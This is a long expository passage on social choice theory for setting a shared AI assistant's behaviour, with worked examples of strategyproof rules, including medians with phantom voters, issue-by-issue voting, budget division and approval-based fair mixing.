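Many people won't have an exact favourite setting but could give a range they find acceptable. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, studies how to combine these ranges into one. He had legal standards such as defamation in mind, but he also mentions developers who want to know whether a language model's answers are too far left or right for people to accept.

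Allowing whatever a majority accepts can leave a gap in the policy. If three people accept 1–6, 2–3 and 4–5, a majority accepts everything from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, but nothing between 3 and 4. Miller's *endpoint rules* avoid this by setting the two ends of the range separately. With n people, the range runs from the p-th lowest of their lower ends to the q-th highest of their upper ends, where p + q is at most n + 1. With p = q = 2, the three ranges give 2–5. This closes the gap, but it also allows the assistant to behave at 3.5, which only one of the three people accepts.

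The values of p and q set how tolerant the rule is. For the ranges 2–4, 3–6 and 1–5, p = q = 1 gives 1–6, which allows everything that at least one person allows. The median version, p = q = 2, gives 2–5. Setting p = 1 and q = 3 gives 1–4, and under this rule one person can extend the range downwards, but extending it upwards takes all three.

Miller proves that the anonymous and strategyproof rules for ranges are medians of the reported ranges and n + 1 phantom ranges, as in Moulin's theorem. Among these, the endpoint rules are the ones where shifting everyone's range by some amount shifts the outcome by the same amount. The proof assumes that people prefer ranges whose two ends are closer to those of their favourite, which excludes some reasonable people. For example, somebody whose favourite is 3–5 and who wants a predictable assistant might prefer the narrower 6–8 to 3–7, although both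 ends of 3–7 are closer to their favourite's.

The result is weaker than Moulin's in another way. With an odd number of people, only the median is efficient, and *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* also shows that with an even number, none of these rules is. Suppose two people want 0–10 and two want exactly 5, and the rule takes the second-lowest lower end and the second-lowest upper end. The outcome is 0–5. If the first two care mostly about the upper end and the others mostly about the lower end, all four would prefer 5–10. The paper also finds that fixing one end of the range in advance and voting only on the other restores protection against groups.

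A developer who needs a single value can still accept ranges as ballots. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (Lederer, 2025) characterises a rule that turns each range into two votes, one at each end, and takes the median of all the votes. The ranges 2–4, 4–6 and 1–5 become 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 6, so the outcome is 4. The rule always picks a setting that everybody accepts, if there is one. It is also strategyproof if each person likes every setting in their range equally and never likes a setting better for being further outside it.

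### What one misfit does

Everything so far relies on single-peaked preferences. The person who thinks a partial answer about drug doses is the worst of all doesn't have them. She ranks the settings, from best to worst, 10, 0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5. The other four people have peaks at 2, 3, 6 and 8. If she reports 10, the median is 6, but if she reports 0, the median is 3, which she likes better. She therefore has a reason to vote for refusing everything, even though she wants full answers.

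The other four still have no reason to lie, whatever she reports, because that guarantee depends only on their own preferences. But the argument that the median is the majority's choice no longer holds. With her honest ranking, 3 beats 6 by three votes to two, 6 beats 7 by three to two, and 7 beats 3 by three to two, so her preferences alone are enough to leave the group without a Condorcet winner.

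Such people exist in politics. *Do Something Politics and Double-Peaked Policy Preferences* reports national surveys in which many Americans preferred both the liberal and the conservative policy to a moderate status quo they thought was failing. *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences* (Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues, 2015) cites surveys about the Vietnam War in which a considerable share of people ranked the existing policy below both withdrawal and escalation.

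Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied populations in which each person has a location on the line and two equally good points, one on either side at the same distance b. Even then, no anonymous, deterministic rule that shifts along with the reports can stop groups from gaining by misreporting. A lottery can stop individuals from gaining. It finds the median location and picks the point b below it or the point b above it with equal probability. If the median location is 4 and b is 2, the policy is 2 or 6. If a misreport moves these points, it moves both away from the liar's location, which never lowers the liar's expected loss. The lottery doesn't help much with a mixed population, because it needs everyone to have two peaks and needs to know the distance between them.

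### Which phantoms hold up best

If a few misfits are unavoidable, a developer can at least make their lies risky. Yoshimura's formula extends the earlier threshold for the median rule to the whole family. Before a misfit can have a safe lie, she must know one more report than the number of phantoms at the bottom end or the number at the top end, whichever is smaller. For five people, the threshold is three reports under the plain median, two under the supermajority rule with phantoms at 0, 0, 0 and 10, and one under the default with all phantoms at 2. In the group of 900 with a two-thirds requirement, it is 301 reports.

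The protected default does badly here because it removes the risk from lying. Suppose the woman who hates partial answers knows that one other person has reported 0. The five can no longer all want more than 2, so if she honestly reports 10, the policy will be 2. If she reports 0, it will be 0, 1 or 2, and she prefers 0 and 1 to 2. The evenly spaced phantoms also have a threshold of one, since none of them is at an end of the scale.

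Yoshimura mentions a different measure that favours defaults: the number of profiles in which anybody can gain by lying. Maus and colleagues showed in 2007 that, among anonymous rules that use only people's favourites and can reach every option, this number is lowest for a rule that keeps the status quo unless everyone names the same alternative. Their result requires more voters than options. Although chances to gain by lying are rare under such a rule, they can be free of risk.

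Nakada and Yoshimura weaken their majority condition to require only that the set of chosen settings contain the median and have no gaps. With some further conditions, including anonymity and efficiency, this leaves the *quantile rules*, a family that includes the median. These rules drop a fixed number of the lowest peaks and a fixed number of the highest, and return the range that remains. For the peaks 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9, dropping one at each end gives 3–8. The ends of this range are also the outcomes of the two supermajority rules, with phantoms at 0, 0, 0, 10 and at 0, 10, 10, 10. The width of the range measures how much the outcome depends on which side needs four votes.

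Even people whose preferences fit the line may lie if they don't understand why honesty is best. A rule is *obviously* strategyproof if the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of a lie. According to *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016), the median fails this test with three or more people. Someone with a peak at 8 may get 0 after an honest report if everyone else reports 0, but 8 after a lie if everyone else reports 8. To see that honesty is still best, they have to compare the two reports separately for each combination of reports other people could make. The only unanimous rules that pass are the lowest peak, the highest peak, dictatorship and combinations of these. The lowest-peak rule is easy to explain, because the developer can raise the setting one step at a time until somebody says stop. In a population of a million,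 however, somebody would probably say stop at 0.

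## Deciding several issues at once when preferences are separable

Suppose the people sharing an AI assistant must settle ten yes/no questions, such as whether it may state drug doses, give an opinion on abortion or swear. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible policies, and there is no order along a single line that everyone would recognise. The obvious procedure is a separate vote on each question. Nobody gains by lying in these votes if preferences are *separable*, which means that what a person wants on one issue does not depend on the outcome of the others.

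### What separability requires

On yes/no issues, a person's preferences are separable if, for each issue, changing the answer from no to yes either always improves the policy for them or always makes it worse, whatever the answers on the other issues. Their favourite policy then shows which answer they want on each issue, but not how much they care about it.

With two issues there are four policies and 24 ways to rank them. A separable ranking must put the opposite of the favourite policy last, and the other two can come in either order. That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 separable rankings. With three issues, 384 of the 40,320 rankings are separable, less than 1%.

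*Additivity* is a stricter condition than separability. A person with additive preferences gives each issue a score and ranks policies by their total score. *Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) gives an example with three issues. Someone who wants a yes on all three might prefer a yes on the first alone to a yes on the second alone, but prefer the second and third together to the first and third together. No set of scores produces that ranking, though it is separable.

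For numerical settings, the matching condition is *multidimensional single-peakedness*. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) defines it as preferring one policy to another whenever the first lies between the person's favourite and the second on every issue. Suppose someone's favourite is 6 for medical questions and 3 for legal ones. She must prefer (7, 4) to (9, 5), because it lies between her favourite and (9, 5) on both scales. She can rank (9, 3) and (6, 8) either way, because each is closer to her favourite on one scale and farther on the other.

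This condition is slightly looser than full separability. Her best medical setting must stay at 6 whatever the legal setting is, but her ranking of settings on opposite sides of 6 can change. For example, she may prefer 4 to 9 when the legal setting is low and 9 to 4 when it is high. For yes/no issues the two conditions are the same.

### Voting on each issue separately

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) shows exactly which strategyproof rules for yes/no issues can reach every policy, if any separable preferences can occur. To build such a rule, the designer lists, for each issue, the *winning coalitions*, which are the groups whose support is enough for a yes. The only restriction is that a winning coalition must still win when more people join it.

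If the rule must also treat everyone alike, each issue gets its own quota. A developer could require two-thirds support on drug doses and a bare majority on swearing. If the rule didn't have to treat everyone alike, the developer could also require a majority of the participating doctors to agree about the doses.

Numerical settings work in the same way, except that each level of the scale has its own winning coalitions. The outcome is the highest level that one of its winning coalitions supports. Border and Jordan (1981) mention in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* that, from 1954, each oil company in the Iranian Consortium voted every year for a total level of output. The consortium adopted the highest level supported by companies holding at least 70% of the shares. Such rules are called *generalized median schemes*, and Moulin's medians with phantom voters are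 the ones that treat everyone alike. According to *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti), every strategyproof rule that can reach every option takes this form when preferences are single-peaked in the multidimensional sense.

Nobody can gain by lying. With everyone else's ballots fixed, an honest ballot gives Ann the point of her option set nearest to her peak on each issue. If her peak is in the set, she gets it. Otherwise, a lie gives her either the same point or one further out on the same side, because its result is also in the option set. The honest outcome therefore lies between her peak and the lie's outcome on every issue, or matches one of them, so she likes it at least as much. On a yes/no issue, the only change a lie can make is to turn an answer she wants into one she doesn't.

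Voting by issue also takes little effort. With ten yes-or-no issues, each person gives ten answers instead of ranking 1,024 policies. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much finer division, treating each query to a deployed model as a separate issue.

### Why a strategyproof rule has to split

Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, proved that if preferences are strict and separable, and the set of possible preferences is rich enough, every strategyproof rule is a collection of separate rules, one for each issue. Under these conditions, a strategyproof rule can't look for better compromises by considering the issues together.

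Suppose a rule uses only people's favourite policies. Suppose also that, with the other ballots fixed and Ann voting yes on drug doses, doses pass if she votes yes on swearing and fail if she votes no. If she wants the doses but not the swearing, and cares far more about the doses, she will vote for swearing to get them. To prevent this, the designer has to make the result on doses independent of votes on swearing.

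The argument depends on people being able to care far more about one issue than another. Otherwise, other rules may work. Border and Jordan give an example with two people and two numerical settings, where each person's loss is the straight-line distance from their peak. The rule draws a wedge of fixed shape with its tip at Ann's peak and picks the point in it nearest to Ben's peak. Neither can gain by lying, even though the outcome on each setting depends on both people's views about both settings. Real participants are unlikely to all weigh every setting equally, so this exception has little practical value.

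### Answering, but only with a warning

Separability fails easily when one part of a policy makes another part safer. Suppose five people vote on whether the assistant should answer risky questions and whether it should attach warnings. Dana wants risky questions answered only if a warning is attached.

| Policy | Value to Dana |
|---|---|
| Answer, with warnings | 10 |
| Refuse, without warnings | 6 |
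| Refuse, with warnings | 5 |
| Answer, without warnings | 0 |

Suppose the other four split evenly on answering, and three of them vote against warnings. If Dana votes honestly on both, answering wins three to two and warnings lose two to three, which gives Dana her worst policy. If she votes for refusal instead, she gets a policy worth 6 to her.

Dana may lie even if she isn't sure that the warnings will lose. Suppose she expects the others to split evenly on answering, and thinks the warnings will pass with probability p. Voting honestly then gives her 10p on average, and voting for refusal gives her 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p. So she gains by voting for refusal whenever p is below about 55%. The count then understates support for answering risky questions, and the developer can't tell that she objected to the missing warnings.

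Yoshimura also gives a threshold for how many other ballots a voter needs to know to lie safely when people vote issue by issue. Each issue has a number of yes votes that guarantees it passes and a number of no votes that guarantees it fails. The threshold is the smallest of these numbers across all the issues. With majority voting and five people it is three, which fits the example, because three votes against warnings defeat them.

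If warnings needed four votes out of five, two known opponents would be enough to block them. A supermajority requirement therefore makes it easier for people who depend on warnings to see that they will lose, and to vote for refusal. Yoshimura shows that with an odd number of people, majority voting on every issue has the highest threshold of any quota rule.

Even weak links between issues destroy the general guarantee. Border and Jordan study people whose losses grow with the square of the distance from their peak. When they allow small interactions between issues, the only strategyproof and unanimous rules are dictatorships.

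The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but people have little reason to lie when the interaction between issues is slight. Suppose Dana's peak is 4 for medical readiness and 3 for the strength of warnings, and for each step the medical setting rises above her peak, she wants warnings a quarter of a step stronger. If the medical setting will be 8 whatever she reports, she now wants warnings at 4. She may gain by reporting 4 instead of 3, but in the quadratic model this reduces her loss only from 16 to 15.

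When the link is strong, as with risky questions and warnings, it is better to combine the two issues into one. The options could be to refuse, to answer with a warning, and to answer without one. Dana's ranking of these is single-peaked, so the median rule gives her no reason to lie. The way an organiser divides up the issues can therefore determine whether people have a reason to lie. But if every issue affected every other, combining them would turn the whole policy into one issue with a huge number of options, and there would be no reason to expect people's rankings of them to be single-peaked.

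### Outcomes that everyone would reject

Even when preferences are separable, voting on each issue separately can produce a policy that everyone likes less than another available one. Suppose three people vote on three features for a shared assistant. Ann wants it to mention allergens in every recipe, Ben wants it to describe every image in words, and Cara wants it to spell out every abbreviation. Each feature is worth 5 to the person who wants it and −1 to each of the others. Every feature loses by two votes to one, so all three people get 0. If all three features had passed, each person would have got 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

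| Features adopted | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the majority result) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allergens | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Allergens and image descriptions | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This can't happen with only two issues and an odd number of people. More than half the people support the result on each issue, so at least one person supports both results and would object to any change. The same argument applies to two numerical settings decided by medians. With three issues, there may be no one who belongs to all three majorities, and in the example there isn't.

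Changing the quotas doesn't help. Suppose a feature needs q votes out of n. If it passes with exactly q votes, n − q people lose, and if it fails with q − 1 votes, q − 1 people lose. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so one of them is at least (n − 1)/2. With three issues and three or more people, some set of ballots therefore puts everyone on the losing side of at least one issue. If each person cares more about that issue than about the other two together, they would all prefer the opposite result on all three. Since quota rules are the only strategyproof and unanimous rules that treat everyone alike, no rule with these properties is efficient for three or more yes/no issues.

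Giving each person control over one issue is no better. Border and Jordan consider two people, each of whom decides one of two numerical settings. Suppose Ann's peak is (0, 0), Ben's is (6, 8), and each prefers outcomes closer to their own peak in straight-line distance. If Ann chooses the first setting and Ben the second, the outcome is (0, 8), which is 8 away from Ann's peak and 6 away from Ben's. Both would prefer (3, 4), which is 5 away from each peak.

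In a population of a million, it is unlikely that everyone would prefer another outcome, because one person who already gets everything they want would not. But the same waste can affect most people. Many small groups may each lose something that matters a great deal to them and gain only relief from a few minor annoyances. Adopting what a minority badly wants makes the majority worse off when there is only one issue, but when there are many, a package of such features could leave nearly everyone better off. Votes on separate issues can't show whether such a package exists.

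People might try to fix this by trading votes. If Ann and Ben vote for each other's features, both features pass and each of them gets 4. A group can therefore gain by misreporting together, which is impossible under the median rule on a single line. But Ann can get 5 by breaking the deal and voting against image descriptions, which then fail. With secret ballots, Ben can't check how she voted. The trade also leaves Cara with −2, so it is not clear that an organiser should want it to succeed.

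A majority vote on whole packages does not settle the matter either, because the majority preferences in the table form a cycle. All three people prefer all three features to none, Ben and Cara prefer none to allergens alone, Ann and Cara prefer allergens alone to the two-feature package, and Ann and Ben prefer the two-feature package to all three features.

Elkind and colleagues explain why single-peakedness in several dimensions restricts preferences so little. If the organisers can choose where to place the options, every profile on up to four options is single-peaked in two dimensions, and every profile on up to 16 options is single-peaked in three. With so few options, they can be placed so that none lies between two others, and the condition then rules out no profiles.

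### When some combinations are impossible

Separate votes can also choose a combination that the developer can't deliver. Suppose there is money to connect users to a pharmacist or a lawyer, but not both. In their paper on voting under constraints, Barberà and colleagues work through an example with the same structure, where each option needs the votes of all three participants and nobody may vote for both. Ann would like both services, but otherwise prefers the pharmacist to the lawyer and the lawyer to nothing. The other two want the lawyer. If Ann votes for the pharmacist, neither service gets three votes, so users get nothing. If she votes for the lawyer, the lawyer wins, which she prefers to nothing.

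No other quota solves this. Three outcomes are possible, and people with separable preferences can rank them in any of the six orders. Someone who wants both services may prefer either one to the other, someone who wants only the pharmacist ranks the lawyer last (and vice versa), and someone who wants neither may dislike either one more. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies. Because the developer removed one of the four combinations, dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that can reach all three remaining outcomes.

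Barberà and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. With separable preferences, limits on what is feasible soon make every non-dictatorial rule manipulable, with very few exceptions. If preferences are additive, more non-dictatorial rules can be strategyproof, depending on the exact form of the limits. Issues that the limits don't affect can still be voted on separately, so if only two of ten issues conflict, only those two need a joint decision.

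The results are more positive for numerical settings. Suppose the total of three settings can't exceed 10, and three people want (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5). Each choice is within the limit, but the medians are 5, 5 and 5, which add up to 15. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, find that the strategyproof rules for limits like these are still generalized median schemes. The winning coalitions must also satisfy the *intersection property*, which ties the votes on the different settings together.

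### Sharing out a fixed total

A developer who trains a model towards several aims has to decide how much weight each aim gets, and the weights must add up to 1. Suppose the aims are helpfulness, caution and brevity, and three people want weights of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each aim gets one vote of 1 and two of 0, so taking the median issue by issue gives every aim a weight of 0, and the weights add up to 0 instead of 1.

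When the medians are not all zero, the developer could rescale them to add up to 1, but this gives people a reason to lie. Suppose Ann wants (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), Ben wants (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and Cara wants (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The medians are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and rescaling turns them into 0.33, 0.5 and 0.17. If Ben reports (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead, the rescaled result is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The total difference between the result and what he wants falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

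Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Vaughan (2021), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solved this problem with *moving phantoms*. For n people, each aim gets the median of the n reports and n + 1 phantom votes. The phantoms all start at 0 and rise to 1, with the same positions on every aim. Because they outnumber the reports, every median is 0 at the start and 1 at the end. Somewhere in between, the medians add up to exactly 1, and the phantoms stop there.

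In one version, called *independent markets*, the phantoms for three people are at 0, t, 2t and 3t, each capped at 1, and t increases until the medians add up to 1. For the three people who each want a different aim, the reports on every aim are 0, 0 and 1, so the median of the three reports and four phantoms is t. The three medians add up to 1 when t is one-third, so each aim gets a third of the weight.

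These rules are strategyproof if each person's dissatisfaction is the total difference, over all the aims, between the weights they want and the weights they get. Suppose Ann lies and the phantoms at first stay still. By the argument for a single line, each median either stays where it was or moves away from the weight she wants. If the medians move by a total of d, her dissatisfaction rises by d. The sum of the medians may now differ from 1, but by no more than d. The phantoms then all slide in one direction until the sum is 1 again. The medians can only move in that direction too, so the total distance they move equals that difference. This can lower her dissatisfaction by at most d, so she ends up no better off than if she had been honest.

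The last step assumes that Ann cares equally about a given difference on any aim. Suppose she wants (0.5, 0.5, 0), Ben wants (0, 1, 0) and Cara wants (0, 0, 1). The independent markets rule gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). If Ann reports (1, 0, 0), each aim gets a third. Her total difference rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so lying leaves her worse off. But if she cares five times as much about helpfulness, the first aim, as about each of the other two, her weighted loss falls from 1.5 to 1.33, so lying helps her. Many people probably do care more about one aim than another, so the guarantee for these rules is considerably weaker than the one for separate medians, which allows people to weigh the issues however they like.

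The designer also has to choose between fairness and efficiency. Another rule in the family minimizes the total dissatisfaction of all participants.

| What three people want | Independent markets | Least total dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0), (0.6, 0, 0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | (0.6, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13) |

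In the first row, independent markets gives each aim weight in proportion to its supporters, while the other rule gives everything to the majority. In the second row, which has four aims, everyone wants the first to have 0.6, but independent markets gives it only 0.5, and all three people would prefer the other rule's result. Freeman and colleagues proved that the only efficient moving-phantom rule is the one that minimizes total dissatisfaction. A developer who wants to protect minorities in this way therefore has to accept some inefficiency.

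### The geometric median

Researchers in machine learning often combine many people's models or updates with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports. On a single line it is the ordinary median, but with several issues it isn't strategyproof. It does resist extreme reports, and unlike a separate median on each issue, it doesn't depend on how the designer draws the axes.

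The geometric median is the point where people's pulls balance if each person pulls the outcome towards their report with the same force, however far away they are. Reporting a more distant point in the same direction therefore doesn't make anyone's pull stronger. On a line, a person can pull only left or right, so an honest report already pulls in the best direction. With two or more issues, a person can also change the angle of their pull, and the honest angle is usually not the most effective one.

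Suppose three people choose settings for medical and legal questions, and their favourites are (2, 0), (8, 0) and (10, 3). The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the three favourites, is (8, 0), because the pulls from the other two people partly cancel there. If the third person instead reports (7.5, 0.6), the other two pulls partly cancel at that point, and it becomes the outcome. Her lie reduces the distance between the outcome and her true favourite from 3.61 to 3.47, because the outcome moves 0.5 further from her favourite on the medical scale but 0.6 closer on the legal one. Taking the median on each issue separately would also give (8, 0) for honest reports, but she could not improve that result by lying.

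El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and Hoang (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, found no general limit on the relative gain from lying. With many participants, however, there is a limit, which depends on how people's favourites are spread out. If they are spread evenly in all directions, there is almost nothing to gain. If they fall mostly along one direction, as they might when views on several issues go together, a single person can gain much more, because the others resist movement of the outcome much more in some directions than in others.

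## Approval voting when people only sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable

Every restriction so far has placed the options on one or more scales, but *dichotomous preferences* don't require one. A person has them if they divide the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, prefer any acceptable option to any unacceptable one, and are indifferent within each group. Someone who cares only whether an assistant's answer is safe, not how the assistant words it, might have them.

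Suppose five people are deciding how a shared assistant should handle questions about drug doses. It could (a) give the dose with a warning, (b) give only the range printed on the packet, (c) ask why the user wants to know before answering, or (d) refuse. Ann accepts only a, Ben accepts a and b, Cara a and c, David b and c, and Ella only d. Under *approval voting*, participants may vote for as many options as they like, and the option with the most votes wins. If all five vote for exactly what they accept, a gets three votes, b and c get two each, and d gets one, so the assistant gives doses with a warning.

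### Why an honest ballot is best

With dichotomous preferences, approval voting is strategyproof, as Brams and Fishburn proved in *Approval Voting* (1978). If Ella votes honestly and an option she accepts wins, she can't do better, because she likes all her acceptable options equally. If an unacceptable option wins, she has already voted for every option she accepts and no others, so she could only take votes from acceptable options or give votes to unacceptable ones. These changes can't help an acceptable option overtake the winner. The same argument holds whether a fixed order or a random draw settles ties.

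The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because nobody with dichotomous preferences ranks three options strictly. One option gets more votes than another exactly when the people who accept only the first outnumber those who accept only the second. Everyone else is indifferent between the two, so the approval winner never loses a head-to-head vote and majority preferences can't form a cycle.

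Brams and Fishburn showed that, among systems in which people vote for some number of options without ranking them, only approval voting is strategyproof for all dichotomous preferences. Voting for a single option is not strategyproof because people who accept several options have to guess which one the others will back. Suppose that, of 21 people, one accepts only a, ten accept only b, and ten accept a or c. Approval voting elects a by eleven votes to ten. If each person has one vote and two of the last ten choose c, b wins by ten votes to nine.

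### When someone has a favourite

The guarantee no longer holds once a person prefers one acceptable option to another. Suppose Ben values b at 10, a at 7, and the other two at 0, and a coin toss settles ties. If the other ballots give a and b two votes each and d one, voting for both a and b leaves them tied, while voting for b alone makes b win and gains him 1.5 on average. If the other ballots give a and d two votes each and b none, he loses 3.5 on average by leaving a off his ballot, because a then ties with d instead of winning. So he should vote for b alone if he thinks the first case is more than 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3, times as likely as the second.

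If everyone else votes honestly, the developer would then count one vote too few for an option that Ben can live with. The distortion is fairly mild as long as people sort options into at most three levels, such as good, tolerable and unacceptable. Brams and Fishburn showed that a sensible voter of this kind always votes for everything on the top level and nothing on the bottom one, so only their votes on the middle level are uncertain.

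When a person has four levels of preference, their best ballot can contradict their ranking. Suppose someone ranks four options strictly, and everyone else is in one of two camps. One camp accepts this person's first and second choices, and the other accepts the third and fourth. If the camps differ by at least two votes, the larger camp's two options tie for the win, and the person's ballot can decide between them. If the person doesn't know which camp is larger, they do best by approving their first and third choices. The developer would then conclude that they accept the third choice but not the second, even though they prefer the second.

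### Dividing the AI's answers

Approval voting gives David and Ella nothing they accept. Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, calls this neglect of minorities a fatal flaw. The usual remedy is to choose a mixture of options, whose weights can be probabilities in a lottery, shares of time, or shares of a budget (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin 2017, *Fair mixing*). For an assistant, they could also be shares of its answers, if people are content with a share instead of a single draw. Each person's utility is the total share given to the options they accept.

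The *conditional utilitarian rule* gives each of the five people control of a fifth of the answers. A person's fifth goes to whichever of their acceptable options has the most votes overall, and is split equally between any that tie. Ann's, Ben's and Cara's fifths go to a, David's is split between b and c, and Ella's goes to d. The rule is a variant of random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and adopts that person's favourite option.

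The *Nash product rule* chooses the mixture that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities. Nobody ends up with zero utility, because that would make the product zero. A small increase in an option's share raises the logarithm of the product at a rate equal to the sum of 1/utility over the people who accept that option. At the maximum, this sum equals the number of people for every option with a positive share. Only Ella accepts d, so her 1/utility must be 5, and d gets a share of 0.2. The same condition gives shares of about 0.51 for a and 0.14 each for b and c.

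The *egalitarian rule* first makes the lowest utility as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Ann | Ben | Cara | David | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nash product | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
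| Egalitarian | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The egalitarian rule seems unsuitable for a large population because it ignores how many people hold each view. If a thousand more people with Ann's views joined, Ella would still get her third.

Giving everyone a share means that dangerous policies can get one too. If 1% of participants accept only an assistant that helps with any request, the conditional utilitarian rule uses that policy for at least 1% of answers. A developer would have to remove dangerous options before the vote.

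### Two properties out of three

A developer might want such a rule to have three properties that conflict. The rule should be strategyproof. It should be efficient, which here means no other mixture increases one person's acceptable share without reducing anyone else's. It should also give everyone some minimal share.

The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof. A person who votes honestly sends all of their own share to options they accept. Their ballot also affects where other people's shares go, by changing which options have the most votes. An honest ballot adds a vote to every option the person accepts and to no others, so no other ballot can send more of anyone else's share to those options.

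The Nash product rule isn't strategyproof. If Ben claims to accept only b, the rule gives a and b 0.4 each, c nothing and d 0.2, and his true utility rises from 0.66 to 0.8. He gains because Ann and Cara still support a, so he can put his whole weight behind b. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the same lie would reduce his utility from 0.7 to 0.6.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005), in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, proved that no rule that treats people alike and options alike can be efficient and strategyproof and also guarantee each of n people a utility of at least 1/n. They conjectured that this is impossible even if the rule only has to guarantee each person a utility above zero. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, proved the conjecture for six or more people and four or more options, without assuming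 equal treatment of people or options. They found the proof, which uses 386 profiles, with a computer.

If the rule treats people alike and options alike, a short proof needs only two profiles. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) give it in slides for a later talk on the result. The proof uses four options, w, x, y and z, and five people with the acceptable sets in the table.

| Person | Honest profile | After person 5 lies |
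|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | w |
| 2 | w, y | w, y |
| 3 | w, z | w, z |
| 4 | x, y | x, y |
| 5 | w, x | x, z |

Swapping x and y in the honest profile gives the same collection of ballots, with persons 2 and 5 trading places, so x and y must get equal shares. Person 4 accepts only x and y and must get something, so both shares are positive. Person 5 doesn't accept y, so gets less than 1.

After the lie, swapping y and z leaves the collection unchanged, so these two options must get equal shares. If each got a positive share, moving y's share to w and z's share to x would leave persons 2 to 5 exactly as well off by their reports and make person 1 better off. An efficient rule therefore gives y and z nothing, and w and x share everything. Person 5 really accepts both w and x, so the lie has raised their utility to 1.

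The profile on the right also shows that the conditional utilitarian rule can be inefficient. It gives w 0.6, x 0.2, and y and z 0.1 each, so person 1 gets 0.6. Giving w 0.7 and x 0.3 would raise person 1 to 0.7 without making anyone else worse off.

| Rule | Efficient | Strategyproof | Some share for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | yes | yes | no |
| Conditional utilitarian | no | yes | yes |
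| Nash product | yes | no | yes |

### How much each compromise costs

The inefficiency of the conditional utilitarian rule may not matter much. Moulin reports numerical experiments in which the rule was more than 90% efficient on random ballots, although in the worst case the loss can grow with the cube root of the number of people. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues show that when there are at most three options, a mixture is efficient if it contains no *dominated* option. An option is dominated if some other option is acceptable to everyone who accepts it and to at least one other person. The conditional utilitarian rule never uses a dominated option, so if the only options are to refuse, to answer with a warning and to answer in full, the rule is efficient and has all three properties.

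The same holds for any number of options if they lie on one line and each person accepts an unbroken range of them. People who could name a range of acceptable settings on the medical scale would meet this condition. This is probably the most useful way for a developer to get around the impossibility, although it again assumes that everyone places the options on the same line.

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove that no lie can more than double a person's utility under the Nash product rule. The honest outcome maximizes the product of all n people's utilities, so the ratios of each person's utility after the lie to their utility under honesty add up to at most n. One person's ballot can reduce the product of everyone else's utilities by at most a factor of e, about 2.72, so the other people's ratios add up to more than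 n − 2. That leaves less than 2 for the liar. For Ben's lie, the five ratios are 0.78, 1.22, 0.61, 1.39 and 1, which add up to 5.

A factor of two is still a large gain, and it doesn't always shrink in larger groups. In one of the paper's examples, nine of twenty people accept only x, eight accept any of y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the other three each accept x and a different y. If the person who accepts x and y₁ is honest, the Nash product rule splits the y share three ways, and the options they accept get a total share of 0.71. If they drop x from their ballot, y₁ becomes slightly more popular than the other two and takes the whole y share, which raises their total to 1. In larger groups of the same kind, a single ballot can raise the liar's total from about a half to 1. In the paper's experiments, somebody could gain by lying in almost every sampled profile, but never by much.

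### Are judgments of AI output really two-valued?

All of these guarantees, for both approval voting and the conditional utilitarian rule, depend on people having no favourite among the options they accept. In the example, if Ben values a less than two-thirds as much as b, he gains by claiming to accept only b.

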